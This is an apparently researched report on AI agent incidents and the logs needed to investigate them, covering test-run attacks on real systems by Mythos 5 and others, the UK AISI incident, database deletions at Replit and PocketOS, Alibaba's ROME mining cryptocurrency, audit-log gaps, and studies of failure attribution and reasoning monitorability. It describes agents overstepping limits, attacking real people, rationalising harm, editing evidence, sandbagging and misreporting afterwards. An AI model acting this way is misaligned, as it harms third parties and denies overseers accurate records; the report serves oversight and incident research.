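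Records of environment state would also have helped. The internal research model lost its target because the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The Opus 4.6 version recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in the harness made the command fail, and it tried seven more times. An alert for an unreachable target or a failed attempt to quit could have led a person to step in before either agent looked elsewhere.

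### An explanation withdrawn

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. The evidence for that belief was the models' reasoning, in which Mythos 5 regularly called the internet simulated.

The same reasoning contained a warning sign. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and was not acceptable. It then dismissed this concern. It didn't recognise the genuine organisations that had certified its connections, and it took the systems' date of 2026, which was correct, as proof that the environment was staged.

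By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that the models were reckless. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The July account was still right about the open connection, and Anthropic maintains that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Sealing the environment and correcting the prompt might have been enough if the models had made a reasonable mistake, but if they tend to explain away evidence that they are causing harm, they also need different training.

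### Testing the models' account of themselves

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had dismissed. It showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the system as real for about 1% of its actions, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

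The comparison is a little unfair to the original model, because the copies had a direct question to answer and hadn't read the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. Leaving out the actions where the original reasoning ignored the question raises the share judged real only to about 1.5%. The false statement is a better excuse, because a model may reasonably trust its operator over a single odd result, but it becomes weaker as such results accumulate over hundreds of actions. In the same test, the gap was smaller for the internal research model, with 31% judged real in the original run and 66% in isolation, although this covered only the period when the model was actively debating the question.

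Anthropic also cut the transcript off at many points and asked the model whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. By about action 250, that share had fallen to around 15%, even though the agent had been on the real internet throughout.

But these answers are new behaviour, and they depend on how the question is worded. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, and in 13% otherwise. Opus 4.7 said it had authority to enter the real company's system in 75% of answers. When Anthropic then asked who had granted that authority and whether it covered a real company, the model always conceded that it had none. The second question may have made the model think properly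 for the first time, or the model may have inferred which answer Anthropic wanted. Follow-up questions alone can't establish which happened.

Resampling was a better test because it measured what the models did after Anthropic had edited their evidence or instructions.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Ambiguous signs that the target was real | At the point of committing to the PyPI plan, the share of replays that mentioned the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%; the model acted about as often as before |
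| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | No uploads by the original route; 22% of replays looked for a simulated alternative |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task | 90% stopped when the reminder came last; 40% stopped when it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing an established business | 67% acted against the company, compared with 69% without the edit |
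| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% acted, almost all of them only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A stronger ban in a message from the operator | None acted |
| Internal research model | Permission to abandon a broken task without penalty | All gave up within four turns of losing the target |

The results suggest a different fix for each model. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so further proof made no difference, but a clear statement of what it was allowed to attack did. The internal research model needed a way to stop. Mythos 5 is the most worrying, because it kept acting after it acknowledged that the target might be real. Because the reminder's effect faded, one instruction at the start of a long run may not be enough.

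Resampling also weakened Anthropic's cautious suggestion in July that newer models might respond better. Anthropic had based this on the internal research model, the newest of the three, which had stopped on its own. When Anthropic restarted that model from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might still have stopped eventually. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. Even a complete transcript can't show whether its outcome was typical, because it records only one run.

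### The UK institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated company networks. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Those 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

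The evaluation had no live monitoring of its own, and an alert for any outside connection would have been useless because the agents were allowed online. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25. The institute discovered the problem on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour.

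The transcripts were especially valuable here because the agent had altered the public evidence. After someone challenged its code change, it edited its earlier activity on GitHub, which hosted the project, to make that activity look harmless. One agent also left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. An investigator would need to connect several transcripts to understand where those agents got them.

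In August, UK AISI could not say how far the agent had believed it was in a test. It had the saved transcripts and access to the same model, so it could investigate by resampling. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers took the transcript up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and compacted it into a summary with the same process as the original evaluation. The summary referred to the real people as "personas", so the researchers replaced this with neutral wording. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for up to 50 turns per run.

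Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with every clarification in place, where "continuing" includes preparing an attack without carrying it out. In separate tests, the researchers gave it the same summaries and asked about the attack directly. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

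These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, where a single clear line was enough to stop Mythos 5 from uploading its package, but the position of the text may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line directly before the model's next action, while the institute spread its clarifications through a long summary, after which the model worked for many turns. Anthropic's reminder also lost much of its effect within three turns.

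Järviniemi and colleagues found the same drift in stated beliefs that Anthropic had found. They questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the runs with all 16 clarifications, and it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. Claude Opus 5 then checked whether new tool results justified the change. It judged that the results pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and towards a link in only one.

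The original transcript also appeared to show the agent refusing the task. The researchers think this refusal came from a separate model that was summarising the agent's reasoning. Similar refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model, when they ran the replays with summarised reasoning. An overseer who saw only the summary could conclude that an agent had declined an attack it was carrying out. The researchers used the full text to study the models' reasoning, and they write that it was crucial to understanding the incident.

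According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute had also kept close to four million messages from past evaluations, which it could search for similar behaviour.

### What the transcripts could not settle

Neither Anthropic nor the institute could rerun the incidents exactly, because the environment had included the live internet, and nobody could return it to its earlier state or attack the same people again as a test. Both instead replayed the incidents with an AI model inventing the tool results. An agent that says these replays are simulated is correct, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. The problem is likely to grow as models get better at noticing simulations. In a related set of 100 simulated scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The institute left that model out of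 its main comparison of the replays because it didn't trust the results.

The replays also began partway through a run, with the agent's earlier harmful actions still visible to the model, so some of the later harm may have come from the model continuing what it had already started. AI models graded most of the results, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

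Compaction adds another uncertainty. After the first compaction in the PyPI run, Mythos 5 almost never acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems, even while it was publishing the package. After the second, it did so about 40% of the time, then settled at around 30%. Anthropic doesn't explain the jump. The institute's summary suggests one way compaction can change a model's answers. It called people "personas", which made a doubtful conclusion look like a fact. Investigators could test this by restarting the model with the original text in place of the summary, if the harness had saved both.

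The models' reasoning may also leave out or misstate the real cause of an action. In one case, a monitor judged the activity harmless based on the model's reasoning. Anthropic looked for unstated doubts in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to the environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these, a tool that translates activations into words produced descriptions of a real environment. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats the finding as weak evidence. Activations don't have to be stored during the run, because anyone with the model's weights and the exact text can recompute them later. This makes complete text more valuable only to those who have the weights.

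Even a perfect account of one run wouldn't show how the model had acquired the tendency. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause. It did find that Mythos 5's training had left out some tasks that reward a model for accepting failure, an omission it now regards as a mistake. Anthropic could test the effect of these tasks only because it had kept a copy of the model from midway through training. It trained that copy with more of these tasks, and the new version averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

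## Failures in deployed products and what their logs lacked

Anthropic and the UK institute could restart their models from saved transcripts, but a company that buys an agent product usually has to rely on whatever the vendor and its other suppliers recorded. The cases below are from 2025 and 2026. Most concern commercial products, but one is a training run at Alibaba in which the first warning came from an ordinary firewall.

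### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's files. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the access appearing in the audit log. He could make this happen by asking Copilot not to link to the file. He described the problem in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

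Korman describes the audit log as empty in these cases. Two more precise accounts, heise online's *AI assistant* and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), report that Copilot still produced an entry, but without the file's name. A company could see that an employee had used Copilot at 3 p.m., but not which contract Copilot had read. Even a complete entry is easy to miss, because Microsoft records Copilot's reading as a Copilot interaction, so a search for ordinary file accesses would not find it.

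Affected companies can't tell from the audit log which files people read this way, or when this began. A company might recover some file names from the copies of Copilot's replies that Microsoft keeps in users' mailboxes for compliance, but somebody would have to read employees' conversations and guess which file each reply came from. Korman found that the gap could occur by accident, but he couldn't show a case because Copilot had cut the old messages from his chat history. He later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the gap a year earlier.

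Microsoft rated the fault "important" and scheduled the full fix for August 17. Office 365 for IT Pros then asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it, and the new audit entry named the files. But Microsoft had told Korman that it didn't plan to inform customers. That decision may do more lasting harm than the fault, because overseers who don't know about the gap will keep trusting the old entries.

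Later that August, researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found a related gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) lists four actions that produced no log entry, although Microsoft had documented them as logged: changing an agent's login requirement, changing its logging settings, sharing it and publishing it. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous visitors, switched off the log of its conversations and extracted its data without leaving a record of those steps. Companies can find out who used Copilot Studio during the gap, but not whether anyone did this.

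Microsoft fixed all four entries by early October 2025. In November, Datadog Security Labs found that the entries for login and logging changes were unreliable again, and in March 2026 Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog found both the original gap and its return by performing each action and looking for the matching log entry. Customers can run the same test, especially after the vendor reports a fix.

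### Replit

Replit is a service whose agent builds and runs applications. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the agent when it deleted a live database. He had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported, from Lemkin's posts, that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

Most of the public evidence is the chat that Lemkin saved and posted. When he pressed the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and "ran database commands without permission", according to Tom's Hardware. Lemkin also seemed to believe the agent's statement that it couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, which also reverses database changes.

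The chat doesn't establish why the agent ran the commands. "Panicked" isn't a cause anyone can check or fix. An engineer would need to know whether the freeze instruction was still in the agent's context when it wrote the commands, and whether anything else enforced the freeze. Replit didn't have a full explanation at first either. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", NDTV reported.

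Recovering the data could also have destroyed evidence. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards any conversation with the agent after the checkpoint. Customers should export the conversation before restoring the database, because they could otherwise lose their own copy of the messages that led to the deletion.

Masad said Replit would separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. SaaStr adds that the agent had lacked access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it couldn't direct users to the rollback. Separating the databases would probably have prevented this deletion, but it doesn't give the customer a better record of the next failure.

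### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Jer Crane, describes how the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential that didn't match while working on test systems on April 24, 2026. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the company's live database and its backups.

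The exact command survives, and it contains the token and the volume's identifier but nothing that marks the sender as an agent. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that its system handled the request as it would one from a person's command line or an automated script. Without PocketOS's account, Railway might have been unable to tell whether an agent, a person or a script had sent it.

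Nobody has established why the agent thought the deletion was safe. When Crane asked it afterwards, it replied that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the test systems and had "violated every principle". Crane calls this "the agent on the record, in writing", but it is weaker evidence than that suggests, because the model wrote it after the event in answer to a question. Anthropic's work on Mythos 5 showed that even reasoning from the time of an action can mislead. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be sceptical of details from the chatbot.

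The rule that the agent quoted in its confession doesn't fit the event well. It forbids destructive git commands, which alter the stored history of a project's code, but the deletion was a request to a hosting provider. Either the agent ignored a broader rule or its written rules didn't clearly cover the deletion. Crane says the rules the agent cited are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his company's own, but he doesn't reproduce the full text. The agent's complete prompt and its transcript from before the deletion would be much better evidence.

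PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane then spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. It later recovered all of it. Railway keeps separate copies for disasters, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

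Railway already held volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours before erasing them. It extended this delay to deletions requested by software and also delayed the deletion of backups. This is the most useful change in these cases, because it preserves the earlier state without requiring anyone to predict which deletion will be a mistake. But it applies to whole volumes, so it wouldn't have saved the retailer's individual customer records.

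### Alibaba's training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba team's paper on an agent model named ROME, reports that during training the agent opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, though no prompt had asked for either. The team had both of the records it needed but didn't connect them at first.

The company's firewall flagged attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like mining. The alerts identified the training servers but not the agent, and the team suspected a wrong network setting or an outside attacker. The violations recurred irregularly over several runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs contained the calls responsible. The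 comparison worked because both records had timestamps, which most actions in the Hugging Face transcripts lacked.

*Let It Flow* describes the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of training, but it quotes none of the agent's reasoning and doesn't report how many runs were involved. Its definition of a stored run makes reasoning optional. Readers therefore can't judge whether the agent had planned to obtain more computing power or had repeated something that training happened to reward.

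The team searched the logs of its whole dataset for similar behaviour, then created training tasks with hidden hazards and examples of safe solutions. These tasks and examples may improve the model. To shorten the next investigation, the team could also give each run its own network address or identifier, so that a firewall alert points to a run straight away.

### Anthropic's Cowork and Claude Tag

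The logging gap in Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, is known from the company's documentation, not from a reported failure. Cowork launched as a preview in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. A March version of *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that Cowork activity didn't appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, the interface through which a company retrieves its employees' sessions. Cowork stored conversations on employees' computers, where administrators couldn't export them. Anthropic advised against using Cowork for regulated work, but it was on by default. If a session had gone wrong, the employer might have had to investigate it from the employee's computer.

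That exclusion no longer applies to Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces a beta that returns prompts, responses and tool activity, along with the user's verified identity. The beta excludes sessions run through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Companies on the cheaper Team plan can use a separate event stream, which also records whether a person approved each action. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the stream exports nothing until an administrator sets it up, and even then it omits content by default.

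Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June 2026, lets employees give Claude tasks by tagging it in a Slack channel. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that the agent's identity belongs to the channel, so by default anyone in the channel can use it. In most connected services, the agent's actions appear under an account the customer created for it. This is an improvement on PocketOS's token because the customer can distinguish the agent from its employees. But the log doesn't identify which employee gave the instruction, and Anthropic states that "There is no per-action log of every task and who asked."

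If the retailer's engineer had used Claude Tag, the database log would attribute all 12,400 deletions to Claude's account. The overseer would have to find the right Slack thread to learn who requested them. Tasks that use an employee's personal connections have the opposite problem, because they appear under that employee's name. Anthropic also warns that a request can go through without appearing in the product's network export. Enterprise customers can check the session transcript.

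### The recurring gaps

| Gap | Where it appeared | What would fill it |
|---|---|---|
| A shared account or token hides who acted or who asked | PocketOS, Claude Tag | An account for each agent, with the run and the requester attached to each action |
| The log has the action but not the input behind it | Microsoft 365 Copilot, PocketOS | The files and instructions the model had received at that step |
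| Nobody saves the earlier state | Railway's software interface, before the change | Delayed deletion, or old values stored beyond the agent's reach |
| The agent's explanation stands in for a record | Replit, PocketOS | The transcript from before the action |
| Changes to logging leave no entry | Copilot Studio | A separate log of those changes, with regular tests |
| Two records exist but nothing links them | Alibaba | Accurate times and a shared run identifier |

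The agent's explanation is the easiest of these gaps to overlook because it reads like a complete answer. It can still be useful if investigators check it against other evidence. The PocketOS agent said it hadn't checked whether the test and live systems shared the volume, and its earlier tool calls could confirm or refute that. Lemkin could have checked the Replit agent's statement about recovery against the company's documentation in a few minutes.

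The gaps also differ in who can fix them. PocketOS could have saved its agent's transcripts and given the agent narrower access, but only Railway could delay deletions on its platform. Microsoft's customers couldn't add the missing file names. A buyer can reasonably ask a vendor to show that its product produces these records before giving the agent access to live data.

### Why public cases are a poor sample

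These cases come from only a handful of companies and are not a random sample, so they can show that a gap exists but not how common it is. The people describing them also have interests to protect. Crane was blaming two suppliers and had contacted lawyers. Railway used its reply to defend its platform and promote its other tools for agents. Datadog sells monitoring, and Korman found the Copilot gap while testing a feature for his own company's product.

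Crane and Abdelwahab agree on the command, the breadth of the token and the immediate deletion, which makes these the most reliable details. Crane says Railway didn't offer narrower tokens, while Abdelwahab says it did but failed to make the choice obvious.

Which cases outsiders hear about depends on publicity. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, the user johanstivenrengifo reported that Railway's own agent had deleted a database and the disk holding its data after being asked to look into a connection error. The disk held about 400 megabytes of backups of a live database. The post received no replies, and the user marked it as solved without saying how. The reported loss resembles the one at PocketOS, which made international news.

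The logs in publicly reported failures may be better or worse than average. A company with good records may find the cause quickly and never publish anything, which would make logs in the public cases look worse than is typical. But if a company's records are poor, it may not notice the failure at all. Sudden, total deletions are also more likely to attract attention, so public cases provide little evidence about failures that take months to surface.

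Incident databases have the same problems because they work mainly from published reports. The AI Incident Database's entry on Replit collects five reports, including The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Its PocketOS entry has three, including Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). The description in the database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* has "reportedly" before most of its claims.

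The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor with summaries written by AI. One summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports "significant data loss", although Tom's Hardware later covered the recovery. Another, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), describes access without audit records but does not distinguish between a missing log entry and an entry without a file name. That difference determines whether an affected company has anything to search.

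A log gets into a database entry mainly when somebody quotes it publicly, as Crane did with the deletion command, so counting the entries that contain one would be a poor measure of how often companies have logs. Database maintainers could learn more by asking the companies involved which records they had, perhaps using the fields that Ezell and colleagues propose. They could publish the answers even when the records themselves have to stay private.

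## Studies of which records reveal a failure

Each company in those cases had one set of records, so nobody can investigate the same failure with a different set. Researchers can approximate this by taking failed runs whose cause they already know, hiding part of the record, and measuring how often an AI model reading the rest still finds the cause.

### What a benchmark score hides

A score is the least detailed record of a test run because it reduces everything the agent did to pass or fail. Kirgis and colleagues compare scores with full logs, which they divide into three parts. The inputs are the task, the tools, the harness settings and any system prompt. The execution is the loop of reasoning, tool calls, results and errors. The outputs are the agent's final submission and its grading, including the information available to the grader and the rules it applied. To tell whether an agent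 cheated, a reader needs the inputs as well as the execution, because a shortcut is cheating only if the task ruled it out.

They read hundreds of logs from public benchmarks and compared the patterns with reports from METR, UK AISI and others. The scores were wrong in both directions:

| Benchmark | What the logs showed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Agents found the answers in online write-ups | Too high |
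| SWE-Bench (software bugs) | Agents looked up later versions of the code | Too high |
| HCAST (METR's set of tasks) | A bug in the scoring | 16% too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | Overly strict limits on numerical answers | 17% too low for Claude Opus 4.5 |

Their own case study is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent must follow a policy document while handling requests from a simulated airline customer. The usual score, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would complete a task five times out of five. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty: nine had expected answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models therefore averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so those tasks measured almost nothing about the agents.

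The corrected score may be somewhat too high, because the procedure looked for faults only in runs marked as failures. It would not have removed a task that wrongly passed bad runs.

Logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. An airline choosing between them would care about that difference.

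Reading logs introduces its own errors. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones. A separate team at Amazon had checked the same benchmark by hand, and the two teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks.

### Finding the faulty step

An engineer who knows that a run failed still has to find the step that caused it. Two datasets from 2025 made this task a standard test. Who&When contains 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, each labelled with the agent responsible and the decisive step. TRAIL contains 148 human-labelled traces.

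The datasets published in 2026 are larger or more complete than earlier ones. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know which step was responsible. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TraceElephant, which has only 220 failed runs, but the failures arose naturally, and the dataset includes everything each agent received as well as everything it wrote.

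Scores are still easiest to compare on Who&When, which is divided into 126 runs by automatically assembled groups of agents and 58 by hand-built ones. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) gives the original results and those of a lightweight alternative. *DeFA* (2026) and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) test newer models, and *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares many kinds of method.

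| Method | What counts as correct | Automatic groups | Hand-built groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI judges, 2025 | Exact step | At most 14% | At most 14% |
| AI judge reading step by step (*DeFA*) | Exact step | 22–27% for both parts together | |
| Small statistical model (*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*) | Exact step | 37% | 24% |
| Best method in *CatchBench* | Exact step | 45% | Not tested |
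| Seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (*TRAJDEBUG*) | The step or one of the three before it | 54–74% | 21–33% |

These figures are less impressive than they look. Random guessing finds the exact step in 12% of the automatic runs, because many of them are short. The small statistical model uses no language model, only easily computed signals such as a step's position, its length and signs of disagreement or error. It was trained on Who&When's own labels, so part of its success may come from learning where faults tend to occur in this dataset, which would be little help at another company. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, the seven language models in *TRAJDEBUG* scored only 13% to 26%, even with the wider window.

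TraceElephant's annotators didn't fully agree on which step was decisive in a failure. When they labelled it independently, their agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled the uncertain cases through discussion.

Part of the difficulty is that "the faulty step" needs a definition. Chen and colleagues choose the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Under this definition, if one agent invents a fact and a second agent assigned to check it misses the error, the fault lies with the second agent. The decisive step at the retailer was then probably the command that ran the script, since until that point the main agent could still have opened the notes and seen the warning. That label is defensible, but it would not lead an engineer to the sub-agent's one-line reply. In their survey, Wang and colleagues similarly object that labeling a single agent or step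 may misplace problems that arise in the communication between agents.

### What happens when a field is removed

TraceElephant lets researchers measure what each part of the record contributes. Chen and colleagues gave an AI investigator the complete traces, then took away the inputs, the metadata or both. The inputs are the exact text each agent received. The metadata covers the task, the agents' settings and the system's design.

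| Record available | Responsible agent found | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Without the inputs, a reader can see the order in which agents wrote things but not what information each had received. An agent that ignored a warning then looks the same as one that never received it. By one estimate, nobody could reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of the cases in Who&When, which records only outputs. This is good evidence for recording which items the model received at each call.

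Being able to rerun the system added less, raising the exact-step score from 30% to 33%, though the method mostly replayed single steps. All of these figures come from tests in which the investigator knew the correct answer to the agents' task. Without that answer, the score with the complete trace fell to 26%. A company investigating an unexplained failure often doesn't have the correct answer.

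Early faults were especially hard to find. In one of the three systems, Magentic-One, the investigator found 52% of the faults that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. The agents' early planning mistakes did no visible damage until much later.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests this kind of delay in a more controlled way. In each run, a system of nine components must update one record, such as a support ticket. In the 216 faulty runs, one component picks a valid reference to the wrong record. Every later step works properly, so the system updates the wrong record, and a final check finds the mismatch. This resembles the retailer's failure, in which every command succeeded.

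Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, read several versions of the runs. In the version that kept only fields with a direct match in OpenTelemetry's conventions, the models recognised nearly every failure but found where it began at most 0.5% of the time. About 99% of their answers named the later step at which the wrong record changed. This version is conservative, and a team that adds its own fields could do better. But the result shows how a dashboard can reliably report failures without containing the data needed to find their causes.

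Zhu and Pu then removed one group of fields at a time. The ranges below run from the weakest model to the strongest.

| Record available | Step where the fault began found |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40–100% |
| Without the reference each component chose | 0% |
| Without the list showing what each reference meant | 9–66% |
| Without links between steps | 56–100% |
| Without tool inputs and state changes | 81–100% |
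| Only tool inputs, state changes, the final check and the error status | 0% |

The study's design partly explains the first zero. The faulty runs come in pairs that differ only in which component chose the wrong reference. When that choice is hidden, the two logs in a pair are identical, so a reader that gives identical logs the same answer can be right about at most one of them, which limits its score to 50%. The models scored zero because 98% of their answers named the step where the bad reference took effect.

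Four of the five models did at least as well without the tool inputs and state changes, which suggests that the extra detail sometimes led them towards a later step. In this test, the final check already identified the record that should have changed and the one that did. The retailer had no such check, so it would still need database logs.

Zhu and Pu checked this result on messier failures, using 218 runs from TraceElephant. The five models found the decisive step in 10% to 24% of runs when they had the full text, and in none when the text was redacted. A company that leaves content capture off should expect similar results when it asks an AI model to explain a failure.

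The models also tended to name a cause when the log didn't contain enough evidence for one. Zhu and Pu gave them pairs of identical logs with different true causes and told them to answer "insufficient evidence" when they couldn't tell the cause from the log. Claude Opus 5 named a single cause anyway in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44% and GPT-5.5 in 87.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. Asking the models to rule out other explanations before answering reduced the rate to 0% for Claude Opus 5, 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39% for GPT-5.5, but made no difference to the other two. With that instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer 34% of the solvable cases, up from 24%. An overseer who uses a model to read logs should test it on a few cases with the decisive field removed.

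### Faults in the surroundings

The cause of a failure can also lie outside the agent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, planted ten kinds of fault, such as slow tools, corrupted results and messages sent to the wrong agent, in the software around five multi-agent applications. The strongest model they tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right kind of fault first in 24.8% of runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing.

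The results depended heavily on whether a fault left an explicit sign. DeepSeek-v4-pro listed the right fault among its top three for 24 of 25 failed tools, where the log contained an error. It did so for only 1 of 25 bypassed guardrails (checks that should block forbidden requests), where the log contained a false "pass". A stronger model might do better on the slow tools, whose delays showed in the timings. To recognise the false pass, any model would also need to know which requests the guardrail should have rejected.

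Zhang and colleagues also gave some of the smaller models a second log, from a fault-free run on the same input. This helped a model with 14 billion parameters recognize more of the failures, with gains of 55 percentage points for oversized inputs and 35 for slow tools. The second log did not help detect bypassed guardrails, because a real pass and a false one look the same in the logs. An approval field has the same weakness unless the record also contains the request and the rule that applied.

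DeepSeek-v4-pro did slightly better with logs that reduced each span to one line than with the full logs, which had a median length of about 108,000 tokens. The short version also cost about an eighth as much. It is a sensible place to start reading, provided the company keeps the full logs.

Zhao and colleagues also shortened the record, but by stopping it partway through the run. They measured how well various methods could distinguish runs that would fail from those that would succeed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On software tasks, the best method averaged 0.82 across four points in the run and reached 0.85 on finished runs. On τ-Bench, the figures were 0.65 and 0.67. The complete record was only slightly better than a partial one for predicting failure. Finding the cause may still require the complete record, because a partial one may end before the step that caused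 the failure.

### Actions alone, or actions with reasoning

Some facts about a run appear only in the model's reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's model o3 considered deliberately underperforming and then answered honestly. A model that had never considered underperforming would have given the same answer, so a log of actions would not show the difference.

Researchers call the usefulness of reasoning to a reader its monitorability. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines one measure of it, the uplift:

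δ = α(CoT) − α(prompt)

Here α(prompt) is the accuracy of the best possible reader who sees only the prompt, and α(CoT) is the accuracy of the best possible reader who also sees the reasoning. Suppose the reader must judge whether a model relied on a hint in its prompt. If the ideal reader is right 60% of the time from the prompt and 85% of the time with the reasoning, the uplift is 25 percentage points. The uplift can't be negative, because an ideal reader can ignore text that doesn't help. The reasoning can mislead a real monitor, however, so adding it may lower the monitor's accuracy.

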